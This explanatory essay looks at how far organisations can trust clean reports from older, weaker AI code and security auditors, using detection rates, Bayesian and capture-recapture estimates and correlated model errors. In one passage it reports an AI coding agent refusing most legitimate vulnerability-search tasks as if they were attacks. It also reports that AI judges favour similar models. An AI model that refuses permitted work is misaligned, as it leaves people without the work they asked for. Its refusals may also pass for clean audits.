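# How much to trust past assurances issued by weaker AI auditors

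## What a clean report from an AI auditor tells you

AI systems now do much of the reviewing that organisations used to give to people. They check code for security holes, contracts for bad clauses, accounts for misstatements and other AI models for dangerous behaviour. A sign-off is an auditor's statement that it examined a named thing and found no serious flaw within a stated scope. People who act on a sign-off without repeating the audit are its relying parties, and the assurance it provides is the confidence they can reasonably take from it.

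AI auditors improve fast, so a newer system may find a serious flaw in something an older one passed. The organisation that relied on the older system then has to fix the flaw, but the harder task is deciding how much to trust that system's other sign-offs. To do that, it needs to know how much assurance they provided in the first place.

By April 2026, an AI agent at Intercom, which makes customer-service software, was approving more than 19% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) in the company's two main codebases with no human reviewer, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. A merged change goes live about 12 minutes later. Intercom also worked with its outside auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records satisfy standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which business customers use to judge a supplier's security. Intercom's engineers therefore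 rely on the agent's approvals, and so do customers who trust the certificate, even if they have never heard of the agent. If a stronger reviewer later found a serious hole in a change the agent had approved, everyone relying on the agent would have reason to question its other approvals.

### What an AI auditor is made of

An AI auditor consists of a model, its harness, its instructions, its computing budget and the files it may open. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and targets and checks its findings. All of these affect the verdict, though people tend to mention only the model, saying that "Claude" or "GPT" approved a change.

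Intercom's agent splits each review among several sub-agents. One judges the description of the problem, another compares the change with its stated intent, and others look at safety, logic and known bad patterns. They work from guidance that Intercom's engineers write and keep correcting, and the agent never approves large changes. Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, has a more elaborate routine. The Linux Foundation's documentation, *sashiko 0.2.5*, describes eleven stages for each patch. The first seven look for problems from different angles, such as execution flow, memory, locking and hardware registers. The other four merge duplicates, throw out weak findings, estimate severity and write the email to the developers. Sashiko can run on Gemini, Claude or other models, so two teams could both truthfully report that it found nothing and have used quite different auditors.

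The harness can change results considerably. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, built SecPRBench, a test of 265 historical code changes that each contain a known security flaw, and ran the same models in different harnesses. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found from 55.8% to 47.5%, mostly because the model reported nothing in more cases. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's share from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, at about ten times the cost. Prompts and budgets changed along with the harness, so it is unclear which of these caused the differences. Changing the model while keeping the harness also changes the findings. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reported that three models in one harness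 had only one issue in common out of 121.

An AI auditor's findings also depend partly on chance. The Linux Foundation warns that Sashiko may find different bugs, or none, when it reads the same input twice. So it makes sense to describe an auditor's ability by a detection rate, and a sign-off that records only the model's name leaves out most of what a relying party would later want to know.

### Detection rates, false alarms and scope

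The detection rate, d, is the share of the flaws present that an auditor finds, for a given kind of flaw and a given effort. Measuring it requires a collection of things with known flaws, and the result depends heavily on which collection is used. Sashiko, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of the bugs behind the last 1,000 kernel commits with a bug-fix tag. The Linux Foundation calls this in some sense better than human, because human reviewers had missed every one of those bugs. That comparison is unfair to the humans, because a collection containing only bugs they missed gives them a score of zero however good they are. The collection also contains only bugs that somebody eventually found. Bugs that nobody has found yet may well be harder to find, as Yang and colleagues concede about their own 265.

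The measured d also depends on how strictly findings are graded. SecPRBench credits a finding only if it explains the root cause of the flaw. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contains the flaw but blamed a different mechanism. Counting those as detections would have given the same auditor a much higher d.

A false alarm is a reported flaw that isn't real. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) gives both detection and false alarm rates for two general-purpose coding agents. They found 131 of 220 known flaws in C and C++ code, about 60%, but roughly two-thirds of their 407 reports were wrong. The false alarm rate also depends on whether you count reviews or single comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) recounts a dispute between two kernel maintainers. Andrew Morton credited Sashiko with a hit rate of about 60%,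 and Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was per review and that the rate for single comments was lower. A review with one correct comment and four wrong ones counts as a hit per review, even though 80% of its comments are false alarms.

False alarms might seem irrelevant to a clean report, which by definition contains none. But they affect what silence means. On the counts that Yang and colleagues published, Opus 5.5 returned an empty report for 6 of the 265 flawed changes (2%) and for about 15% of the same changes after repair. An empty report from it was thus a fairly good sign. MiniMax M3, the weakest model in the test, returned an empty report for 20% of the flawed changes and 24% of the repaired ones, so its silence carried hardly any information. (The comparison is rough. A repaired change can contain other flaws.)

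In most organisations, someone reviews the findings, dismisses the false alarms, and treats the item as clean if no serious finding remains. "Clean" has that meaning below. The detection rate therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. If the AI reports 60% of the flaws and the reviewer wrongly dismisses one genuine finding in five, the combined detection rate is 48%.

A clean report covers only what the auditor examined. One of the flaws in SecPRBench comes from the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime. A change made a function expect one kind of table index, but an existing caller, which the change did not touch, kept passing another. A reviewer who looked only at the changed lines could find nothing wrong. Approvals that look identical can also cover very different searches. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes an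 agent at the web-hosting company Vercel that reviews and merges 58% of the changes to one large codebase. The model sorts changes into high and low risk, and it chooses low when it sees no evidence of risk. Its approval means that a change looks like a harmless kind, not that anything searched the change for flaws.

Even within its scope, a clean report is an opinion about what a search found. It does not guarantee that no serious flaw exists, or bind anyone to pay for or repair one that appears. The Linux Foundation supplies Sashiko without warranties of any kind. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change stays accountable for the outcome even if the agent approved it, and the company notes that human reviewers had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. One can at least ask a human reviewer to explain their reasons. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability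 Detection* (2026) argues that when a language model calls a function safe, nobody can distinguish a genuine analysis from a coincidental match with its training data. If that is right, trust in the opinion has to rest on the auditor's track record rather than the wording of its verdict.

### Flaws found and flaws ruled out

An audit produces a list of the flaws it found and a claim that there are no other serious ones. The two differ greatly in how reliable they remain over time.

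Take an audit of the Miden VM, a system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports that tools his team built with AI agents turned up an unchecked input that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal account holders' funds. Once the developers close that hole, it makes no difference whether a strong auditor found it or a weak one got lucky. No later discovery about the auditor can reopen it. The claim about the rest of the code has no such independence. (The same audit produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of the code are correct. Those are a claim of absence with support of its own, and most audits deliver nothing like them.)

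A vulnerability that was found and fixed stays fixed only if the fix worked. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two models patch six complex vulnerabilities and found that the patches often closed only some of the vulnerable paths, or passed the tests without fixing the root cause. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, reports that 26% of the study's fixes that had to span several files, functions or code paths fully worked. He also relays a later criticism that some of the prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that 86% of the patches did block the exploit supplied with the task. The two figures can both be right, because a patch can block one exploit without closing every route to the flaw. The fixes recorded in an old audit therefore need to be checked separately.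 Once a fix is confirmed, new evidence about the auditor is a reason to lower confidence only in the audit's claim that no other vulnerabilities exist.

### The arithmetic of a clean report

Suppose an organisation submits 1,000 similar code changes, and 400 of them contain a serious flaw. An auditor with a detection rate of 0.5 catches 200 of these and passes the other 200, along with the 600 sound changes. Of the 800 changes with clean reports, 200 are flawed, so a change with a clean report still has a 25% chance of containing a serious flaw.

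In general, let p be the probability of a serious flaw before the audit. A share p(1 − d) of all items is flawed and passes anyway. The share that passes, flawed or not, is 1 − pd. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that a flaw remains after a clean report:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This is Bayes' theorem. A clean report from an auditor that never finds anything (d = 0) leaves the probability at p, and one from a perfect auditor (d = 1) reduces it to zero.

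Now suppose the organisation was wrong about its auditor and d was really 0.1. The auditor caught 40 of the 400 flawed changes and passed 360, so 360 of its 960 clean reports, or 37.5%, were wrong. The organisation thought a clean report had lowered the risk from 40% to 25%, but it had lowered it only to 37.5%, one-sixth of the assumed reduction. When a stronger auditor finds a flaw that the old auditor missed, the discovery shows that one old report was wrong. It is also evidence that d was lower than people assumed, which is a reason to trust all of the old auditor's clean reports less.

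For large systems, which surely contain more than one flaw, it is more natural to estimate how many flaws remain than whether any do. If someone expects λ serious flaws before the audit and the auditor catches each with probability d, then λ(1 − d) should remain. The same calculation works for a whole archive of past audits. If a thousand approved items averaged 0.4 serious flaws each before auditing, they had 400 flaws in total, of which 200 should remain if d was 0.5 and 360 if it was 0.1. The formula treats λ as fixed, but if an auditor finds a dozen serious flaws where people expected two, they have reason to raise λ, and so to expect that the auditor missed more flaws too.

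However, d should be estimated separately for each kind of flaw. In SecPRBench, Opus 5.5 found 85.6% of the memory-safety flaws (such as reading past the end of a buffer) but 61.6% of the logic errors. Averaged over eight models, the rates were 73.1% and 51.5%. A third of the logic errors were in the JavaScript engine V8, where every kind of flaw was hard to find, but with V8 left out, each model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 percentage points. If p = 0.4 for each kind, a clean report from Opus 5.5 leaves a 9% chance of a memory-safety flaw and a 20% chance of a logic error.

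Pooling memory errors and logic errors misleads most when the audited program has a different mix of them than the benchmark. Opus 5.5 found 74% of all the flaws in SecPRBench, so it should miss about 1.0 of the four flaws expected in a program. But if that program is a billing system in a language that prevents most memory errors, and 3.5 of the four expected flaws are logic errors, Opus 5.5 should miss about 1.4.

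Other auditors are also better at finding some kinds of flaws than others. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) tested a tool called Creed, which found 90% of memory-related flaws (there were only ten) and 75% of 40 flaws that depend on what the code means. Several rival tools did noticeably worse on access control and input validation, where the reviewer has to understand what a particular permission or check is for. Flaws spread across several files were also harder to find. In SecPRBench, the eight models together found 69.6% of the flaws with a single root-cause file and 38.5% of those with five or more. So a clean report can be good evidence that code has no buffer overflows but poor evidence that its access controls work.

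### When nobody knows p and d

This reasoning requires values for d and p, which a relying party rarely has. Benchmarks give some idea of d, but only for other people's code and for flaws that somebody has already found. Nobody publishes p for a company's own contracts or codebase.

Companies often cite outcomes instead. At Vercel, 671 low-risk changes skipped human review and engineers later reverted none of them, which puts the revert rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But engineers revert a change only when somebody notices trouble, and a security hole can sit in production for years without causing any. Engineers also reverted only 2 of 513 similar changes that did get a human review. These changes had little wrong with them, so the record is evidence of a low p and almost no evidence about d. Intercom's best-known figures, a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code against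 5.39% for human-written code, compare who wrote the code and don't measure how many flaws the reviewing agent catches.

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have faced a version of this problem for decades. When British regulators licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the original requirement for its protection software was a failure probability no worse than 1 in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the wider plant showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. The reasoning seemed to be that if we are fairly confident of the strong claim, we may treat the weaker one as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield et al., 2011) describes this reasoning and examines whether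 such an argument can ever be valid.

Their answer was the start of a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior, meaning a probability for every value the unknown quantity might take. Experts find it hard to give even one or two of these probabilities honestly. In the conservative version, they state only the beliefs they can defend. The analyst then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result any of them gives.

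Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the simplest case. An assessor has confidence c that a system fails with probability at most a, and is sure that it is no worse than b. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is then

c·a + (1 − c)·b

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is no worse than one in a billion, and considers one in a thousand the worst plausible value. The bound is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times worse than the claim, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the assessor cannot rule out any value, the worst plausible value, b, is 1. In that case, 99% confidence in a rate of one failure per 100,000 demands supports a bound of only about one in 100. The informal argument from Sizewell would have supported a much stronger claim.

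The same method can be applied to a clean report, although it was described for failures in operation, not flaws that auditors miss. It gives a security team a defensible estimate without requiring it to know d exactly. Suppose the team accepts p = 0.4 and is 90% confident that d is at least 0.5. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90% chance that d is exactly 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is zero. For a single report, only the average value of d matters. Here it is 0.45, so the formula gives a 27% chance that a flaw remains, compared with the naive answer of 25%. At 60% confidence, the average falls to 0.3 and the chance of a remaining flaw rises to 32%.

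The calculation also shows a limit to how far better benchmark scores can lower the worst case. If the auditor's makers claimed a perfect detection rate and the team still had only 90% confidence in the claim, the worst case would be 6%. To lower it further, the team would need more confidence in the score, for instance from a test on the team's own kind of code.

Doubt about an auditor's competence matters more when you have many reports from that auditor. If ten items in a row come back clean, the competent auditor described above would produce such a run about 11% of the time, and the blind one always would. The probability that the auditor is blind therefore rises from 10% to about 51%. But p might instead be far below 0.4, which would explain the run equally well. You can't tell good code from a bad auditor by clean reports alone, so you need outside evidence about d, such as a re-audit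 of a sample.

In its original field, the method gets that outside evidence from use. Each demand that the system handles without an accident makes the worst case slightly less believable. Starting from 80% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, Bishop and colleagues need 1,000 accident-free demands before they can believe a bound of 1 in 10,000. Trouble-free use can also support an old sign-off, but only for flaws that ordinary use would trigger and somebody would notice. The standard calculation assumes that test inputs resemble real operation and that no failure goes unseen. Attackers deliberately choose inputs that ordinary users never send, so three years without trouble are weak evidence that a program has no security hole.

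The method's developers acknowledge its limits. The 2011 paper calls its conservatism "very unforgiving" where there is no long record of failure-free working. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) stresses that a prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be for another, so nobody can compute a single safe prior and reuse it for every claim. It also cites work showing that small departures from the usual assumption of independent outcomes can change the results significantly. This matters a lot for AI auditors because their misses on similar code probably have similar causes.

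The method also takes the 90% as an input, so somebody still has to justify that figure. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini et al., 2025) asks what regulators, insurers and users should make of expensive safety analyses that so often turn out wrong, and calls for companies and regulators to study how often and how badly such claims have failed. For an AI auditor, the nearest equivalent is to have a second, stronger auditor check the same material.

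## How much more a stronger auditor finds, and what all auditors miss

The best-known case of a stronger AI auditor following a weaker one comes from Mozilla's web browser, Firefox. In February 2026 Anthropic searched Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two months later, Firefox 150 fixed 271 more flaws, which Mozilla had found with a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that ordinary use, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that anybody has built a working attack. Mozilla rates flaws by their symptoms, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

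Taken at face value, the two searches found 293 flaws, and Opus 4.6 found 22 of them, or 7.5%. Many of the others were surely already in the code when it searched, since Mozilla's published sample of the later fixes includes a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Mythos Preview must have missed some flaws too, so the true share would be even lower. If Opus 4.6's detection rate really were 7.5%, its clean report on an item with a 40% chance of a serious flaw would lower that chance only to 38%.

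The capability gap between two auditors is the difference in their detection rates on the same kind of flaw. The Firefox totals don't measure it, because almost everything else changed along with the model. In the first search, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 look for known vulnerabilities in past versions of Firefox, then search the current version, starting with the JavaScript engine and widening from there. The later fixes were in table layout, the colour picker, network code and much else. In between, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems, which feed a program masses of odd inputs to make it fail. The harness let the model write and run test cases, and Mozilla ran many copies in parallel, each assigned to one file.

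Opus 4.6 also found more in that harness. In its first experiments, Mozilla used the model to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a compromised web page and the rest of the computer, and it found "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities". The April figures are consistent with this. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Apart from the 271, its own staff and tools found 111, roughly a third of them by running models other than Mythos Preview in the same harness. That is about 37 in a month, compared with 22 from the original search. Nobody can turn 37 and 271 into detection rates without knowing how much computing time each model got.

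The same doubt applies to the wider jump in discoveries that spring. Several organisations with early access to Mythos Preview reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. But Anthropic had given its partners up to $100 million in computing credits, and a weaker model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws and raised fewer false alarms, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is unclear. In the heavily audited curl library, for example, it found one low-severity flaw that earlier tools had missed.

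A second audit found much more in radare2, a tool for taking programs apart. Its maintainer, pancake, had fixed everything that an OpenAI security programme found early in 2026. He recounts in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) that Anthropic's scanner then sent him 372 reports in one email, each with steps to reproduce the fault, and that he spotted no false positives among them. He gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which compiles the program with a memory-error detector, runs it and verifies each finding. A second auditor can therefore find hundreds of flaws in code that an earlier one had checked, or almost none.

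### Giving every model the same test

To measure the effect of the model alone, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team kept everything else the same in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing, for instance by returning a wrong answer. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the set-up. The team collected 21 such bugs from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. Each model got the code as it stood before the repair and had to supply an input that made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each.

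Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, so the detection rate on this test rose from 5% to 71% in about fourteen months. If an item has a 40% chance of containing such a bug, that chance falls to 39% after a clean report from Sonnet 4.5 and to 16% after one from Mythos 5.2.

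With only 21 bugs, luck could easily explain the four-bug difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but not the fourteen-bug difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2. Some of the bugs had been public since 2016, so the models might have seen them in training. To check for this, the team asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Still, the results show a large capability gap, and they are much better evidence of one than the Firefox totals.

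The test also suggests why models miss bugs. When the team told Mythos 5 which rule the program should obey, it found 20 bugs instead of 11, a bigger improvement than the next model brought. A different method, in which the model argues informally that the code is correct and looks for where the argument fails, went from 8 bugs to all 21. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise nearly every violation once it knew the rule, but it hadn't known what the program was for. An old audit whose auditor had a good specification may therefore deserve more trust than a newer one whose auditor had only the code.

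### When a newer model is a better auditor

*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) tested 11 models on code from Android apps, smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and internet-connected devices, and found that no model was consistently the best. This seems quite different from the earlier findings, but all 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study compares models of similar age. The testing was also uneven. Only two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3, ran on all four datasets, while the other nine ran on a single set of 100 short Android samples. Automatic scanners supplied the labels for two of the larger datasets, so a model lost marks when it correctly disagreed with a scanner.

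Even among those old models, newer ones did not always perform better. The survey *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had the best average detection score on the 100 Android samples, 6.7 out of 10. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI had made to run faster, scored lower.

The two studies are compatible. Release date is a good guide when the models come from one developer, were released many months apart, and do the same job in the same harness, but it is a poor guide between developers, between releases a few weeks apart, or when the newer model is a cheaper or faster variant. SC Media reported that Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, found that the inexpensive open-weight model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code at spotting one kind of access-control flaw. The flaw lets a user open somebody else's records by changing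 a number in a request.

According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known vulnerability and asks for an input that triggers it. An auditor deciding whether a program contains any vulnerability gets no such description, so a high CyberGym score is weak evidence that a model's clean reports can be trusted.

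A newer model can also be useless as an auditor because it refuses the job. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog I've done some things, describes a small test on nine flaws that Mythos had found. Google's Antigravity agent refused in eight of the nine cases, apparently because it took the search for vulnerabilities to be an attack. The blogger got results from Gemini by connecting to it directly. If a company's software had logged those refusals as reports without findings, the company would have had eight clean reports on code that the agent had not audited.

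### What repeated runs and better harnesses add

An AI auditor's findings depend partly on chance, so the easiest way to improve them is to run it again. How much this helps depends on whether each run finds different flaws. Suppose an auditor finds 30% of flaws in one run. If it has an independent 30% chance of finding each flaw on every run, three runs will find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If it finds the same 30% every time, three runs will still find 30%.

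Real auditors seem to miss some flaws by chance and others because of blind spots. In *Will It Mythos?*, a small open-weight model, Gemma 4, found four of the nine flaws, as many as GPT-5.5 and more than Google's leading commercial models. It had more attempts than the others because the software running it kept crashing, and one of the extra attempts found a hard flaw that only Opus had found until then. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports all-or-nothing results instead. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the flaws in Botan and FreeBSD in all three runs, but on a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three and GPT-5.4 in none. Three failures don't prove a blind spot, because a model with a 30% chance per run would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. But if GPT-5.4 does have one there, finding the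 flaw will take a run of a different model, such as Opus 4.6, rather than a fourth run of GPT-5.4.

The instructions can matter as much as the model. The software company WorkOS found a serious flaw when a person guided a frontier model through a code review. When its engineers then asked models in general terms to look for security problems in the same code, the models missed the flaw. The engineers kept rewriting the instructions to spell out each reasoning step the models had skipped, until the models found the flaw fairly reliably. This is good evidence that the first instructions were poor, but weaker evidence that the new ones are good in general, because the engineers tuned them on a flaw they already knew about.

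How much code the model sees at once also matters. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 eventually succeeded once and missed seven times under one way of dividing up the code. When it received single functions, six of its eight attempts matched the two best frontier models. Showing the model one function at a time makes the task easier, but it may hide flaws that depend on how two functions interact.

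A harness that can run the program is especially good at removing false alarms. Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to audit code by reading alone, but gave up because so many reports were wrong. Once the model could build a test case and watch the browser fail, speculative reports mostly disappeared. Having fewer false reports helps detection indirectly, because engineers have time to look at more code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes also using execution to check code that the model considers safe. The model writes down its assumptions about the code, and a fuzzer then tries to break them.

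Adding tools doesn't reliably help, though. In Anthropic's logic-bug test, neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs reach which parts of a program, found any of the 21 bugs without the rules. *Will It Mythos?* found that full-featured coding agents cost more than a simple harness and did no better. All this makes it hard to tell how outdated an auditor is from its model alone.

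### Three models and one codebase

If auditors differ this much, running several on the same code should reveal what each one misses. Echo, a security company, did this with Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in the three-model study mentioned earlier, published in November 2026. The published counts are useful even though Echo sells a service that hunts for vulnerabilities with several models at once, and so gains if customers believe that one model is not enough.

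The models examined two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, all popular and actively maintained, in the same harness. They raised 446 findings. Mitchell reports that Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, leaving 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and 1 by all three. Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project. GLM-5.3 found valid issues that both of the others missed, and it cost $22 to run, compared with $303 for Mythos.

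Only Mythos found one of the flaws, which lets 512 bytes of bad input crash a web service. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, relays Echo's explanation that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. A larger budget might have let GLM-5.3 find the flaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol needed to look for other kinds of attack.

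Not all of the 121 issues are confirmed vulnerabilities. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. Of these, 31 were confirmed at that severity, 11 could be exploited but did much less damage, and 13 could not be exploited. GLM-5.3, one of the models being compared, wrote the exploits for every model's findings, so a real flaw that it failed to exploit may have been counted against the model that found it. Each model also ran only once per project. Two runs of the same model would have disagreed somewhat too, so without repeat runs we can't tell how much of the disagreement between models is due to chance.

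### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and it works for flaws too. Suppose one auditor finds 40 flaws in a program and a second, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 were already on the first list. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding the flaws that the first auditor missed, its 30 findings are also 30% of the total, so the program has about 100 flaws. Together the auditors have found 58, which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

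With three searches there is more to go on, because you can count how many flaws had exactly one finder and how many had two. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator that uses these counts. To see where it comes from, let N be the unknown total and suppose that each search has the same chance q of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. The expected numbers of flaws with no finder, one finder and two finders are

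f₀ = N(1 − q)³

f₁ = 3Nq(1 − q)²

f₂ = 3Nq²(1 − q)

If you square f₁ and divide by f₂, q and N drop out except in the combination 3N(1 − q)³, which is three times f₀. So the number of unfound flaws is f₁²/(3f₂), which people usually write as (2/3) × f₁²/(2f₂). Echo's counts are f₁ = 100 and f₂ = 20, so the estimated total is

121 + (2/3)(100²/(2 × 20)) ≈ 288

By this estimate, the three models together found 42% of the flaws and missed about 167. Each model alone found about one in six. Chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 210 to 420 total flaws.

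The formula assumes the counts are correct, and its result is sensitive to errors in them. Deciding whether two models have reported the same flaw takes judgement, and a false alarm raised by only one model is counted the same way as a hard flaw that only one model could find. The table gives two examples of how such errors would change the result. The second assumes that false alarms are about as common as they were among the 55 findings that Echo tried to exploit.

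| Case | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as Echo reported them | 121 | 288 |
| Ten flaws each appear twice, once under each of two models | 111 | 182 |
| A quarter of the single-model findings are false alarms | 96 | 190 |

The estimator also assumes that the searches are independent. If the models share blind spots, they tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, which makes the estimate too low. The same happens when some flaws are harder than others for every model, which is why statisticians treat Chao's figure as a lower bound in that case.

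When models search different places, the estimate of unfound flaws is instead too high. In an extreme case, three auditors each read a different third of the code and find every flaw in it. Their lists don't overlap, so a formula that gives a higher estimate when overlap is smaller would give a very large one, even though no flaws remain. Choosing files at random doesn't cause this error, but it does occur when one model tends to skip what another reads, or is strong where another is weak. Echo's pooled counts may have this problem because different models led on different projects, so separate estimates for each project would be safer.

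The simple model with q = 1/6 predicts 1.3 flaws found by all three of Echo's models, and the actual count was 1. This match is reassuring, but it can't rule out shared blind spots, because the counts would be the same if the code had another 500 flaws that none of the three could ever find. Only a better auditor can reveal such flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that, by October, an unreleased model had found attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. So 288 is an estimate of how many flaws auditors like these three could find between them with more attempts, and the total number in the code may be much larger.

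For an organisation with old sign-offs, the most useful figure is the old auditor's detection rate, which can also be estimated from the overlap in findings. Suppose a new auditor examines the same version of the code that the old one approved and finds 50 serious flaws, 10 of which the old auditor had reported. The old auditor's detection rate is then about 20%. Shared blind spots make this estimate too high, because flaws that neither auditor can find are not counted. The method also requires the original code. Mozilla had already repaired the 22 flaws from the first search before Mythos Preview examined the code, so Mythos Preview could not have found them again, and we can't infer anything about either model from the lack of overlap.

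### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much the same text and code, so there is reason to expect that they err together. Raw agreement is a bad measure of this, since two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compared how often models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

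κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the errors are independent, and 1 means the models always agree. (Their version uses the probabilities that models assign to answers.) If two auditors each find half the flaws and their errors are independent, they would agree on 50% of flaws, counting those both find and those both miss. If they agree on 75%, κ is 0.5.

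Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the accuracy of those models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

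This makes second opinions less useful, because the auditors that people most want to combine may be the ones whose mistakes overlap most. However, the evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions and older models. Looking for flaws in a large program is a different task, where models can get different results simply by reading different files or checking for different problems. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that four models found 53 categories of vulnerability in two codebases, far more than any one of them found alone. Claude was strong on flaws in a program's overall design, GLM-5 on tracing where data goes, and Gemma 4 on suspicious patterns in single lines. In Semgrep's test on whole files, Opus and Qwen 3.6 succeeded on opposite cases.

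Little overlap between two auditors' findings doesn't show that their misses are independent. If each auditor finds one flaw in six, then even with no correlation both miss 25 of every 36. Their lists look different, but most of the flaws are on neither. To measure how correlated their misses are, you need code whose flaws you already know, including ones that no model has found.

Auditors sometimes miss the same problem because they all lack the same fact, and supplying that fact helps more than adding another auditor with the same gap. In the earlier version of the Android study, *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Android Application Vulnerability Analysis* (2024), the nine models did worst on apps that use libraries with known security problems, scoring an average of 2.11 out of 10, probably because the libraries were missing from their training data. Kouliaridis and colleagues report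 that Code Llama's detection rate in this category rose from 30% to 100% when it could retrieve relevant documents. The missing rules in Anthropic's logic-bug test were a similar problem with a similar solution.

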